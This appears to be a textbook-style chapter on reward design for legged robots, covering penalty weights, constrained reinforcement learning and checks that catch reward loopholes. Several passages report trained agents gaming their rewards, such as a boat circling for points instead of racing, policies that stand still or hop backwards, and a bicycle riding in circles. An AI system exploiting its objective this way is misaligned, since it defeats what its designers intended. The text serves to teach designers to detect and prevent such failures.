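### Accurate physics does not price damage

A better simulator makes a policy's speed more likely to carry over to the physical robot, but it doesn't give the policy an incentive to avoid damage. If a foot hits the ground hard enough to crack a gear, a good simulator may reproduce the force correctly, but a reward with no term for force won't penalize the impact.

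More accurate simulation can also make a robot more dangerous. The baseline policy's errors had kept Spot slower than its motors allowed. The fitted simulator removed that accidental limit, and Spot's speed rose from 3.7 to 5.2 m/s, which nearly doubled its kinetic energy from about 220 to 440 J.

The Hound, Spot and the sprinting humanoid all trained with some penalty on hard footfalls. The Hound's penalty is 6 times the square of the foot's vertical speed just before landing, so a landing at 1 m/s cancels the reward for a full step of perfect speed tracking. Shin and colleagues added it because their simulator does not reproduce how a foot bounces, which made hard landings unreliable on the real robot. The penalty probably also reduces wear, but they did not measure this.

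Because of these penalties, the running experiments don't show what a robot would do with a speed-only reward and an accurate simulator. None of them tested that reward on hardware. The prediction that such a robot would pound its joints is based on the physics of motors and impacts, and on simpler experiments with robot hands and drones.

The Beijing races show that speed achieved outside the simulator can come with a collision. According to Rojas, the robot that ran 100 m in 8.86 seconds slammed into a padded wall at the finish and threw sparks from its waist. TechRadar's *Humanoid robots are breaking our world records at the Robot Games* calls stopping safely the biggest hurdle for these machines. The clock stops at the finish line, so failing to brake afterward doesn't affect a robot's recorded time.

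## Adding penalties: how the weights are set and how they fail

Accurate physics alone doesn't make a robot learn to land softly or keep its motors cool, so designers add penalty terms for torque, impact, tilt and jerky commands. The weight on each term sets how much speed the robot should give up to avoid one unit of, for example, torque or jerk. If the weight is too small, the penalty doesn't change the robot's behavior, and if it is too large, the best policy may be to stand still.

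### A walking reward, term by term

Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) trained seven kinds of legged robot with existing reward functions and published every term and weight in *Bridging the Gap*. The table shows the reward for Unitree's four-legged A1, Go1 and Go2 robots, which have twelve joints each. The last column applies each weight to an example value.

| Term | What it measures | Weight | Example per step |
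|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking | exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the velocity error in m/s | 1.5 | 1.5 with no error, 0.55 at 0.5 m/s |
| Turning | exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the turning-rate error in rad/s | 0.75 | 0.75 with no error |
| Vertical velocity | Square of the body's vertical speed | −2.0 | −0.08 at 0.2 m/s |
| Roll and pitch rate | Sum of the two squared rates | −0.05 | −0.05 at 1 rad/s |
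| Joint torque | Sum of squared torques | −0.0002 | −0.96 with every joint at 20 N·m |
| Joint acceleration | Sum of squared accelerations | −0.00000025 | −0.12 with every joint at 200 rad/s² |
| Action change | Squared difference between successive commands | −0.01 | −0.03 when every command changes by 0.5 |
| Foot air time | Time the feet spend off the ground | 0.01 | 0.003 for 0.3 s |

The 0.25 in the tracking terms is the square of a width, 0.5 m/s, which sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. The penalty on squared torque approximates a penalty on motor heat. The acceleration penalty discourages jerky joint motion, including the jolt when a foot hits the ground. The action-change penalty applies to the policy's commands, before the motors respond.

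The foot air time bonus slightly rewards longer steps to offset a side effect of the penalties. A robot can keep its torques and accelerations low by shuffling with its feet barely off the floor, but it then trips on uneven ground. The bonus has a weight of 0.01 on the Unitree quadrupeds, 0.125 on the heavier quadruped ANYmal, and 0.25 on two humanoids.

### When standing still earns more than walking

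Suppose an operator commands one of these robots to walk at 1 m/s, and we count only the velocity and torque terms. If every joint exerts a torque τ, the penalty is 12 × 0.0002 × τ².

| Behaviour | Velocity reward | Torque penalty | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking at 1 m/s with 20 N·m per joint | 1.50 | −0.96 | 0.54 |
| Walking at 1 m/s with 30 N·m per joint | 1.50 | −2.16 | −0.66 |
| Standing still with 10 N·m per joint | 0.03 | −0.24 | −0.21 |

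The policy should walk if walking takes 20 N·m per joint, but stand still and ignore the command if it takes 30 N·m. The two options are equally good at about 27 N·m.

This calculation leaves out the other terms. Most of the remaining penalties apply to a moving robot and hardly at all to a standing one, so the real threshold is somewhat lower. If the command is to go straight and the robot doesn't turn, the turning term adds 0.75 to all three rows, which keeps their order but raises the total for standing still above zero. The reward for these three robots has no penalty for falling, so at −0.21 per step a robot could improve its return by falling over and ending the episode.

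A heavier load can also make standing still score better than walking. This would happen if a payload raised every torque by 45%, both the 20 N·m for walking and the 10 N·m for standing. An engineer who tuned the weights on an unloaded robot might then find that a loaded robot trained with the same reward learns to stand still.

The engineer can also run the calculation backwards. If walking should remain worthwhile up to 35 N·m per joint, the torque weight has to satisfy

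weight = (1.50 − 0.03) / (12 × (35² − 10²)) ≈ 0.00011

or about half the published value. This gives a starting point with a physical meaning, although the weight still needs testing with the other terms in place.

The threshold also depends on the commanded speed. At a command of 0.2 m/s, a robot that stands still is only 0.2 m/s too slow, so it earns 1.28 of the 1.5 available. Walking would add 0.22, enough to offset an increase in torque from 10 to about 14 N·m per joint at most. A narrower width would make standing still less attractive at slow commands but cause problems at fast ones.

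At a command of 3 m/s, the tracking term gives almost no reward to a robot at rest or to one moving at 1 m/s. An untrained policy that starts to move therefore incurs penalties without a noticeable gain in reward. The tracking curve was similarly flat for the Hound when its policy stopped following fast commands. Starting with slow commands and widening the range later keeps the robot on the part of the curve where moving faster increases the reward.

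Weights that suit one robot can be wrong for another. ANYmal's torque weight is 0.00001, one twentieth of the Unitree value, and its tracking weight is 1.0. With the same standing torque, walking at 1 m/s would be worthwhile up to about 91 N·m per joint. On the humanoid Unitree G1, the torque weight is 0.00000015, so a leg joint at 50 N·m reduces the reward by less than 0.0004 per step. The reward for the Unitree H1, another humanoid, has no torque term at all. These differences partly reflect the size of the machines, but a designer who copies a weight from another robot still doesn't know how it will balance torque against speed on the new one.

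### A commanded speed and the highest speed

A tracking term caps the reward the robot can earn by moving well. In the example, walking earns at most 1.47 more per step than standing, so any gait that adds more than 1.47 per step in penalties earns less than standing.

A reward proportional to speed has no such ceiling. Suppose the designer replaced the tracking term with 1.5 points for each metre per second and kept the torque penalty. Walking at 1 m/s with 30 N·m per joint would still total −0.66, but running at 4 m/s with the same torque would total 6.0 − 2.16, or 3.84. The torque penalty would therefore deter walking but not running. For any fixed penalty on a fall or a hard footfall, there is some speed at which the reward offsets it.

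Under a speed reward, if the torque penalty grows with the square of speed, the total reward is w·v − c·v². This peaks at v = w/(2c), so the ratio of the weights sets the robot's speed. Doubling the speed weight w would double the best speed, if the motors allowed it. Under a tracking reward, the operator sets the speed, and the weights mainly affect how the robot moves at that speed and how closely it follows the command. The operator can command 0.3 m/s near people and 2 m/s in an empty corridor without retraining the policy.

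Some designers cap the speed reward, as Bellegarda and Nguyen did at 6 m/s. Coholich, Murtaza and colleagues capped it at 0.5 m/s for one of their simulated quadrupeds to encourage a stable gait (*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion*, 2025).

### Earning reward without going anywhere

Penalties can also fail when the robot avoids them by giving up the task, as Huang and colleagues' robot hand did when it stopped touching the block. Bonuses for good style can also lead a robot to give up the task, because it can often collect them while standing in place.

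Coholich and colleagues trained their quadruped to step on a series of targets, two feet at a time. The robot tended to lift its feet off the targets as soon as it hit them, so they added a reward for keeping the previous pair of feet in place. They also penalised slipping feet and sudden changes in command. A robot that never moves gets the best possible score on all three terms, because its feet stay on the old targets without slipping and its commands don't change.

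They addressed this by adding another reward term. A built-in generator produces the basic stepping motion, and the policy controls its frequency. The new term gave a reward when the generator entered the phase in which the feet swing forward, multiplied by that frequency, so a robot that stood still lost this reward. But a robot can also earn it by stepping on the spot, so the reward for reaching new targets still has to make travelling worthwhile.

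The problem recurred in a second, higher-level program, which chose where the feet should go using the trained network's estimate of future reward. Choosing the footsteps with the highest estimate would have made the robot step in place, so Coholich and colleagues added a term that favored moving in a chosen direction.

Established benchmarks have similar gaps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined the rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks. Of 67 learned policies, 9 earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and the two researchers who rated them judged all nine unnatural. To rule out training as the cause, the researchers also scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Few people would call either motion walking, but both policies earned about as much as the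 learned ones.

### Loops, and shaping that cannot create them

Designers often add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping, because an untrained policy is too unlikely to succeed by chance. If a robot can undo its progress without losing the reward, it can earn the same reward repeatedly.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. On a circle 20 m across, the bicycle earns reward for 20 m of progress on one half of each lap and loses none on the other half.

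OpenAI described a similar loop in 2016 in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the designers expected a high score to mean a good race. Instead, the trained boat circled in a lagoon where targets kept reappearing, and it caught fire and crashed into other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

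Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several known failures of this kind to the form of the added reward and found a form that avoids them. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for every state, such as minus the distance to the goal. At each step, the robot receives an extra reward of

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount factor. Ignoring discounting, the robot gains 1 point for each metre towards the goal and loses 1 for each metre away, so a full circle earns the bicycle nothing.

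With discounting included, the extra rewards over an episode of T steps add up to

γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The policy can't change the starting state s₀. If the final term is zero or the same for every policy, shaping adds the same amount to all their returns, and the best policy stays the same.

This result depends on three conditions that are easy to break. The potential must depend on the state and not on the command, the shaping formula must use the same discount factor as the training, and the potential must be zero in every state that ends an episode. Suppose the potential Φ is the robot's forward speed in metres per second. A robot that accelerates to 3 m/s gains 3 points and loses them when it stops. If it crashes at 3 m/s and the designer has not set the final potential to zero, it keeps the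 points, so a shaping reward meant to be harmless favours a crash over a controlled stop.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends their result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task.

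Potential-based shaping cannot replace a penalty for damage, because a penalty on torque or impact is supposed to change which policy is best, and this form of shaping never does. A designer can use shaping to help a robot find the goal, but the penalty for broken glasses has to be in the main reward.

The guarantee also covers only the best policy, not how close training gets to it. Across 29 simulated tasks, *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* found that this kind of shaping did no better than training on the task reward alone. But the experiments used each benchmark's existing helper reward as the potential, so they are weaker evidence about potentials built from distances and subgoals using Ng and colleagues' methods.

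### Raising the penalties gradually

A penalty that suits a trained robot can be too harsh for one that is still learning. Early gaits are clumsy and use a lot of torque, so a policy may settle on standing still before it finds a gait that earns more reward than it loses in penalties. To avoid this, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), who trained a policy for ANYmal in simulation and then ran it on the real robot, multiplied the penalties by a factor k that starts low and approaches 1. They updated k at each training iteration by raising it to a power slightly below 1.

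For the Unitree example, suppose that k starts at 0.3 and the power is 0.997. At first, walking with 30 N·m per joint totals 1.50 − 0.65, or 0.85, while standing totals about −0.04, so even a clumsy walk earns much more than standing. This advantage shrinks as k rises, and after about 500 iterations, when k passes 0.77, standing earns more. By then the policy needs to have found a way to walk with less torque.

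This kind of schedule changes what the robot learns first, but not which policy is best at the end. If every gait on this robot needs at least 27 N·m per joint, the full penalty will still favour standing in place, and the designer will have to change the weights or the robot. Ahn and colleagues' smoothing method, CATS, uses the same kind of gradual increase.

### Charging for energy

Penalties on torque, acceleration and foot motion can conflict, and each needs its own weight. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested how natural a gait a single energy penalty could produce. They rewarded a four-legged robot for following a target speed and staying upright, and penalised the mechanical power of its motors. The robot developed different gaits at different speeds, and on flat ground these resembled the gaits of horses and sheep. On rough ground the gaits became irregular, as animals' gaits do.

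The energy penalty works well here because many gaits can follow the same speed command and so receive the same tracking reward. The penalty then determines which of these gaits scores highest without worsening speed tracking, and the designer doesn't have to specify when each foot should land. At a fixed speed, the gait that uses the least power also uses the least energy per metre.

A torque penalty is still needed alongside an energy penalty. Mechanical power is torque times joint speed, so a joint that holds a load without moving uses no mechanical power, even while its motor heats up. In the standing example, an energy penalty would be zero and the torque penalty 0.24. Low energy use also doesn't guarantee good balance. Without its ZMP reward, the skating humanoid used less energy but fell more often.

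### Putting the task ahead of the helper terms

Choosing weights by hand means guessing how much each helper term will interfere with the task. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* proposes a method called HEPO that adjusts this balance during training. Write J for the return from the task itself and H for the return from the helper terms. HEPO looks for the policy π that maximises

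J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

where π_H is a second policy, trained only on the helper terms. The main policy may use the helper terms as long as it does the task at least as well as the policy that follows nothing else.

The main policy receives (1 + α) times the task reward plus the helper reward at each step. If the main policy does worse on the task than π_H, the algorithm raises α so that the task counts for more. If it does better, the algorithm lowers α, though never below zero. Each policy collects half of the training data and both learn from all of it, so training π_H does not require extra simulation.

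On the 29 benchmark tasks, HEPO had a 62% chance of beating a policy trained on the expert-written helper rewards alone. Its advantage was larger when the rewards were poor. The researchers asked twelve graduate students to write rewards for a simulated arm that opens a cabinet. HEPO averaged 0.94 over the middle half of the runs, on a scale where 1 is the result with the original expert reward, while ordinary training on the students' rewards averaged 0.44. Two of the students had given the distance term the wrong sign, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

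HEPO has a serious drawback for robots that should be careful as well as fast. In the benchmark's walking tasks, the task reward is distance or velocity, and everything else counts as a helper term. HEPO can raise the weight on speed but not on balance or gentleness. If a penalty for hard footfalls slows the robot too much, HEPO reduces the penalty's influence. A designer who wants to keep such a penalty has to include it in the task reward and choose its weight by hand again.

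### Checking a reward before training

Designers can catch some mistakes just by calculating the return for a few possible outcomes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) develops eight such checks and applies them to rewards from 19 publications on self-driving cars, ten of which it examines in detail.

One check compares the returns for a car that stays parked and a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Everybody would rank the parked car higher. Knox and colleagues could calculate both returns for nine of the ten publications, and in seven of those the crash had the higher return.

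A reward can pass this test and still accept far too many crashes. The next check therefore finds the success rate p at which setting off has the same expected return as staying parked:

G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash)

Here G is the return from each outcome. At that success rate there are p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash, and the crash itself happens half a trip in, so for a trip of length L the car drives

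(p/(1 − p) + 0.5)·L

between crashes. Any policy that crashes less often than this scores higher than not driving.

Suppose a car earns 100 points for a 10 km trip, 50 for half the trip and nothing for staying parked. With a crash penalty of 40, crashing halfway still earns 10 points, more than staying parked. With a penalty of 150, crashing halfway scores −100, so driving has a higher expected score than parking as long as fewer than half of the car's trips end in a crash, which means it averages more than 15 km between crashes. For driving to score higher only when the car averages more than a million kilometres between crashes, the penalty would have to be 10 million points.

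Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 crashes. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often would still score higher by driving than by not driving. One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes have minor consequences, but the other eight were for ordinary driving.

The same check works for a robot that carries glasses. If it earns 1 point for each glass it delivers and loses 5 for each one it breaks, it gains points on average as long as it breaks fewer than one glass in six. A designer who would accept one broken glass in a thousand needs a penalty of 999. Most people would not arrive at either penalty by looking at the formula, but they can say what breakage rate they would tolerate.

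Such a large penalty can teach a car not to move, because an untrained policy crashes constantly. Knox and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or raising the crash penalty in stages until it reaches its true value. They insist that the final value should reflect the risk people will accept, not the penalty an untrained policy can learn under.

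Several of their other checks apply directly to walking robots. A designer should look for missing outcomes, since a reward that leaves out passenger comfort permits violent acceleration. They should also look for overlapping terms, such as penalties on joint acceleration and on changes in command. When a trained policy does something odd, the designer can calculate the return for that behaviour and for the same behaviour without the odd part. If the odd version scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

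Knox and colleagues also warn against rewarding a method instead of an outcome. At least 13 of the 19 publications did so, for example by rewarding cars for staying near the centre of the lane or penalising lane changes. A penalty on changing lanes would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. The bonus for foot air time is suspect by the same standard, because keeping a robot's feet in the air is not itself a goal. Walking rewards contain many such terms, and designers keep them because they help training.

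These checks need only a few outcomes that people can rank with confidence. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) measures how well a reward's ranking of many behaviours agrees with a person's. The result is unreliable if the person's stated preferences don't match what they want.

### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Most designers find their weights by training a policy, watching it and changing the reward. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward this way. A reward tuned like this can fit one training algorithm and its settings but work poorly with others.

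To observe how people design rewards, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning an hour to train an agent in a small grid world. The task was to keep the agent from being hungry for as many steps as possible, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. Participants chose the algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

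Although the participants had only four numbers to choose, 53% of them submitted a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts. One participant gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1.0 for being both. The agent could collect 0.3 at every step by standing at the water and drinking, so the best policy was to do that and never eat, even though the ranking of the four situations looks sensible.

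Most participants (83%) talked about how good each situation was when they chose reward values, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues found that the rewards failed mainly because participants overlooked this accumulation. Robot designers make the same mistake when they give a small bonus for standing steadily without calculating how much it adds up to if the robot does nothing else.

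Many participants also fitted their rewards to their choice of algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with the DDQN algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000 with it.

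A larger computer experiment tested 5,196 rewards for the same task with different discount factors. The ranking of the rewards at a factor of 0.99 had a correlation of only 0.07 with the ranking at 0.8. An engineer who changes the discount factor to make training more stable may therefore need to choose the reward again.

These figures come from one simple task, and the participants were mostly students working for an hour, so the percentages may not apply to a robotics team that spends months on a reward. *Bridging the Gap* provides a more realistic comparison. Sabatini and colleagues reused rewards that engineers had designed for PPO, the usual algorithm for legged robots, without changing them for SAC, which had performed poorly in large parallel simulations. After they corrected how SAC explores, handles time limits and estimates future reward, it matched PPO's return on the four-legged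 robots and exceeded it on the humanoids. However, SAC's results varied more between training runs, and on the G1 humanoid a high return did not always come with natural movement.

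## Replacing penalties with hard limits

Engineers often know the torque above which a gearbox fails or the force above which a cup cracks, but they can't look up the right weight for a penalty. Constrained reinforcement learning lets them specify the torque or force as a limit, and the training algorithm sets the penalty weight.

### Maximising return under a limit

The standard model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and command. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions. Each gives a number at every step, such as the contact force in newtons, and has a limit d. The problem is then to

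maximise J(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d for every cost

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected cost, either summed over an episode or averaged over the steps.

The most common method moves each limit into the objective with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. With one limit, the objective (called the Lagrangian) is

L = J(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

For any fixed λ, this is an ordinary reward with a penalty of weight λ, since λ·d is a constant. Here, though, the algorithm changes the weight as it trains. After each round it measures the cost and sets

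λ ← max(0, λ + β·(J_C(π) − d))

where β is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit. It falls, but never below zero, while the policy has room to spare.

Take the 4 kg hand from the collision examples, which hits a hard surface with 400 N for every metre per second of speed. Suppose that it covers the last 10 cm at a constant speed v of at most 0.5 m/s, that the reward is minus the time this takes in milliseconds, and that an engineer limits the force to 100 N. For a given λ the policy minimises 100/v + λ·400·v, so its best speed is 0.5/√λ, or 0.5 m/s if λ is below 1. With β = 0.05, training goes as follows:

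| Updates so far | Multiplier | Contact speed | Peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 m/s | 200 N |
| 1 | 5.00 | 0.22 m/s | 89 N |
| 2 | 4.47 | 0.24 m/s | 95 N |
| 3 | 4.20 | 0.24 m/s | 98 N |
| 4 | 4.08 | 0.25 m/s | 99 N |

The multiplier settles at 4, where the force is exactly 100 N. A multiplier of 4 means that raising the limit by 1 N would save about 4 milliseconds per contact.

An engineer who guessed the weight of 4 could have reached the same result with a plain penalty, but the two methods give different results when the task changes. If the hand has to cover 40 cm at contact speed instead of 10, hurrying saves more time, and a fixed weight of 4 lets the force double to 200 N. The constrained version raises the multiplier to 16 and keeps the force at 100 N.

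The step size still has to be chosen carefully. With β = 0.5, the forces in the example cycle through 200, 28 and 53 N forever. Real policies change only a little between updates, which makes the swings smaller but doesn't remove them. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trace such oscillations to the form of the update, which responds only to accumulated past violations. They damp the oscillation by adding one term for the current violation and another for how fast the cost is changing.

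### Limits from a data sheet

In *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot. They set limits of 3 N·m on motor torque, the most the robot's motors should produce, and 50 N on the force on each foot. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) had their program read the permitted joint speeds and torques from each robot's description file, which lists its parts and motor ratings for the simulator.

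The reward for a four-legged robot in *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) multiplies the squared force on each foot by −0.00002, so a 50 N footfall reduces the reward by 0.05 per step. An engineer can't look up this weight in a data sheet or tell from it what force the robot will end up using.

Limits set in physical units are also easier to reuse on different robots. Kim and colleagues trained six four-legged robots and the humanoid Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kg, using three reward terms and eleven limits. The only reward weight they retuned between robots was the one for torque. They also adjusted several limits, mostly for obvious reasons such as a smaller robot's shorter legs.

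Some limits do not come from a data sheet. Kim and colleagues chose their limit on foot slip by looking at training logs. A motor's torque rating is set to protect the motor, so it can't be used to determine how hard a robot hand can grip a glass without cracking it, and most household objects have no published breaking force.

### One hard contact in a hundred

The constrained formulation limits an expected value, so a policy can satisfy the limit and still produce the rare hard contact that an engineer most wants to prevent. Suppose a policy makes 100 contacts, 99 at 15 N and one at 515 N. The average is 20 N, which satisfies a mean limit of 20 N. But the 515 N contact would break most things in a kitchen, and it is far above the 280 N limit used earlier for brief contact with a person.

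In *Saute RL* (2022), a simulated car driving to a goal sometimes had safety costs far above the average. Under ordinary Lagrangian training, the cost averaged 16.7, but 10% of the values were above 51 and 1% were above 64. A variant that targets the worst outcomes lowered the average to 1.0, but 1% of its values still exceeded 39. The paper's own method, which adds a variable to the state, averaged 0.2, and its 99th percentile was zero.

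Some quantities suit a limit on their average. A foot on a slippery slope will slide a little whatever the policy does, so Kim and colleagues limit the average slip. For joint torque, joint speed and body contact, they instead limit the probability that the robot leaves the permitted range. They record a 1 whenever it does and a 0 otherwise, so the average is the rate of violations, which they limit to 2.5%.

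The policy with the 515 N contact would still meet a limit that allows 1% of contacts to exceed 50 N, since only one contact in a hundred does. A probability limit also treats contacts of 51 N and 515 N as equal violations. The engineer can lower the permitted rate to 0.1%, but would then need about 3,000 contacts without a violation to be 95% confident that the policy complies. A simulator can produce these in minutes, much faster than a real robot handling glasses.

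### Taking away future reward

CaT makes the loss grow with the size of the violation. At each step, it computes a termination probability

δ = max over all limits of p·min(1, excess/worst)

Here "excess" is how far the robot is over a limit, "worst" is a running average of the largest excess in recent training data, and p is the highest probability allowed for that limit. The simulated robot keeps moving but earns less, because the algorithm multiplies the reward at this step and every later one by 1 − δ.

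If a joint exerts 3.5 N·m against the 3 N·m limit, the worst recent excess is 1 N·m, and p is 0.25, then δ is 0.125. Ten such steps in a row leave the robot with 26% of its later reward. Gentle steps before or after can't cancel the loss, though they could if the limit applied to an average. This method, like ending an episode when the robot falls, works only if the rewards are positive.

Dividing by the worst recent excess keeps the signal useful throughout training. Early on, when the robot sometimes stamps with 515 N, a 60 N footfall barely counts. As the worst stamps disappear, the same footfall counts increasingly heavily.

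Chane-Sane and colleagues set p to 1 only for foot force and for collisions of the knees or body. For the other limits, they raised p from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. When they set p to 1 for every limit, the robot learned nothing and its return was zero, because an untrained robot is always breaking some limit and so never earned a reward. In simulation on flat ground, CaT exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for an earlier constrained method that penalises violations with a fixed weight. CaT also earned more reward.

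They then ran the policies on the real Solo-12, over stairs, a slope and a 24 cm platform about as high as the robot's body. Each row below averages 160 attempts with four separately trained policies.

| Training | Obstacles crossed | Time with any joint above 3 N·m |
|---|---|---|
| Following the speed command is a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Following the speed command is itself a limit | 90.6% | 1.7% |
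| Style limits apply on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The first version often did not attempt to climb the stairs sideways, which partly explains why it succeeded less and exceeded its torque limit less. With the speed command as a limit, the robot crossed the stairs sideways twice as often but exceeded its torque limit more.

The last row shows the effect of conflicting limits. The style limits keep the body within about 6° of level, which looks natural on flat ground, but a robot can't climb onto a platform without tilting. Chane-Sane and colleagues normally switched these limits off on rough terrain. Leaving them on cut success by more than half, and the robot also exceeded its torque limit more often than in either of the other versions.

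### Penalties and limits on the same robot

Those tests compare constrained methods with one another. Kim and colleagues also compared limits with penalties. One of their examples starts with a nearly speed-only reward, which a simulated robot earned for moving forward at more than 1 m/s, with a small penalty on torque. The robot moved fast, but parts other than its feet touched the ground or each other in 32% of steps, and its feet slid at an average of 1.1 m/s.

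They tried to fix this by adding penalties and, separately, by adding limits:

| Training | Velocity reward | Steps with body contact | Foot slip | Mismatch with a trotting gait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.94 | 32% | 1.10 m/s | 50% |
| Three penalties, after nine rounds of tuning | 0.87 | 0% | 0.12 m/s | 3% |
| Three limits, after three rounds | 0.92 | 0% | 0.09 m/s | 2.4% |

The penalties interfered with one another. Raising the weight on body contact from 1 to 100 nearly eliminated the contact but more than doubled the slip. The final weights were 10,000, 1,000 and 10,000, which would have been hard to guess. Still, this is one small example, and the people who tuned the weights were proposing the alternative. They mostly changed the weights by factors of 10 or 100, so finer tuning might have closed the remaining gap in speed.

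They also tuned a reward with twelve terms on their own robot, Raibo, and then used it on ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy, changing only the torque weight, which they scaled by mass. ANYmal C followed commands much worse and held its hips far from their normal angles. The constrained version transferred with little loss. On Raibo itself, the tuned penalties at first gave a lower tracking error, 0.36 compared with 0.50 for the constrained policy. The difference came from the shape of the tracking reward, and with the same shape the constrained policy's error was 0.37.

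*ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a hard limit with a penalty on a real robot, BRUCE, a humanoid 70 cm tall that weighs 4.8 kg. The researchers trained one policy with a limit of 60 J on the energy the motors used during a 24-second walk, an average of 2.5 W, and a second policy with a penalty on the same quantity. The real robot walked at about 0.12 m/s with both policies, in ten runs of 10 seconds each. Its motors used an average of 1.75 W with the limited policy and 3.91 W with the penalised one.

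They tried nine penalty weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Small ones hardly reduced the energy, and large ones made the robot fall. This is puzzling at first, because a Lagrangian with a settled multiplier is just a penalty with a particular weight. The likeliest explanation is timing. Huang and colleagues start the multiplier at zero, which gives the robot the same early leniency as a penalty raised gradually. They didn't test a gradual penalty, which might have done as well. The right weight may also have lain between two of the nine. (The paper prints the multiplier update with its sign reversed, but in the experiments the multiplier rose when energy was too high, as it should.)

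The comparison has other weaknesses. Huang and colleagues picked runs with similar speeds from a larger set, and the penalised policy used 2.2 times as much energy as the constrained one on the robot but only 1.4 times as much in the training simulator. They also had to search for the 60 J limit rather than take it from a data sheet. They tried 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 J and chose the lowest at which the robot still learned to walk steadily in the time allowed. This search took five trials instead of nine, and "60 J" is easier to reason about than "0.03".

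### A task made only of limits

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, drop the reward altogether. They describe the whole task as limits, written as quantities g that must not be negative on average, and train the policy to maximise

Σ λ·(expected discounted sum of g)

The multipliers take over the role of the weights, and the algorithm sets them. The robot was Tachyon 3, which has six telescopic legs with wheels and had to stand up from random poses. Its limits were:

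- every hip within 0.001 rad and every knee within 0.001 m of the upright pose at the end
- no falls
- no contact between the body and the floor
- no hip turning faster than 2 rad/s
- a nearly level body at the end

None of these limits specifies how the robot should get up, and the final pose counts only at the last step. Ishihara and colleagues wrote five ordinary rewards for comparison, and the robot failed to reach the upright pose with any of them, though they don't claim that no reward would work. The policy with all five kinds of limit stood the real robot up from all 19 starting poses they tried.

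Their simulated tests with fewer limits show that a list of limits, like a reward, can leave out something important. With limits only on pose and falling, the fastest hip movement averaged 3.0 rad/s. Adding a limit on floor contact cut contact from 0.5% to 0.1%, but the robot then swung its legs faster, with hip movement reaching 8.9 rad/s. Adding a limit on leg swinging reduced that to 1.1 rad/s, but floor contact rose to 1.0%. With all the limits in place, floor contact was 0.6%, although its limit was zero.

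If the limit is zero, the cost can never drop below it, so the multiplier can only rise or stay where it is. One early string of falls therefore leaves a permanently high weight on falling.

Ishihara and colleagues also note that their method doesn't suit tasks that call for pure maximisation, such as walking as fast as possible. A limit can set a minimum speed, but making the robot go as fast as it can requires a reward. A designer who wants a fast robot therefore has to either combine limits with a reward for speed or decide what speed is enough, and the second option is better for many jobs.

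### Limits that the policy misses, or can't measure

Adding limits doesn't guarantee that training will satisfy them. BRUCE's original two limits covered energy and left-right symmetry, and Huang and colleagues added three more, on self-collision, foot speed at contact and foot clearance. Episodes became much shorter because the robot fell, and none of the three algorithms they tested met the self-collision limit. They suggest that a humanoid's narrow support area leaves too few acceptable ways to walk. But they took the new limits from values that the two-limit policy had already reached, so the algorithms failed to find a policy that roughly met all five limits even though one existed.

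Kim and colleagues, by contrast, met eleven limits on a simulated Atlas, also a humanoid. When the current policy breaks a limit, their algorithm loosens that limit to slightly above the policy's current level, so that a new policy always has a limit it can meet. The algorithm then tightens the limit as the policy improves.

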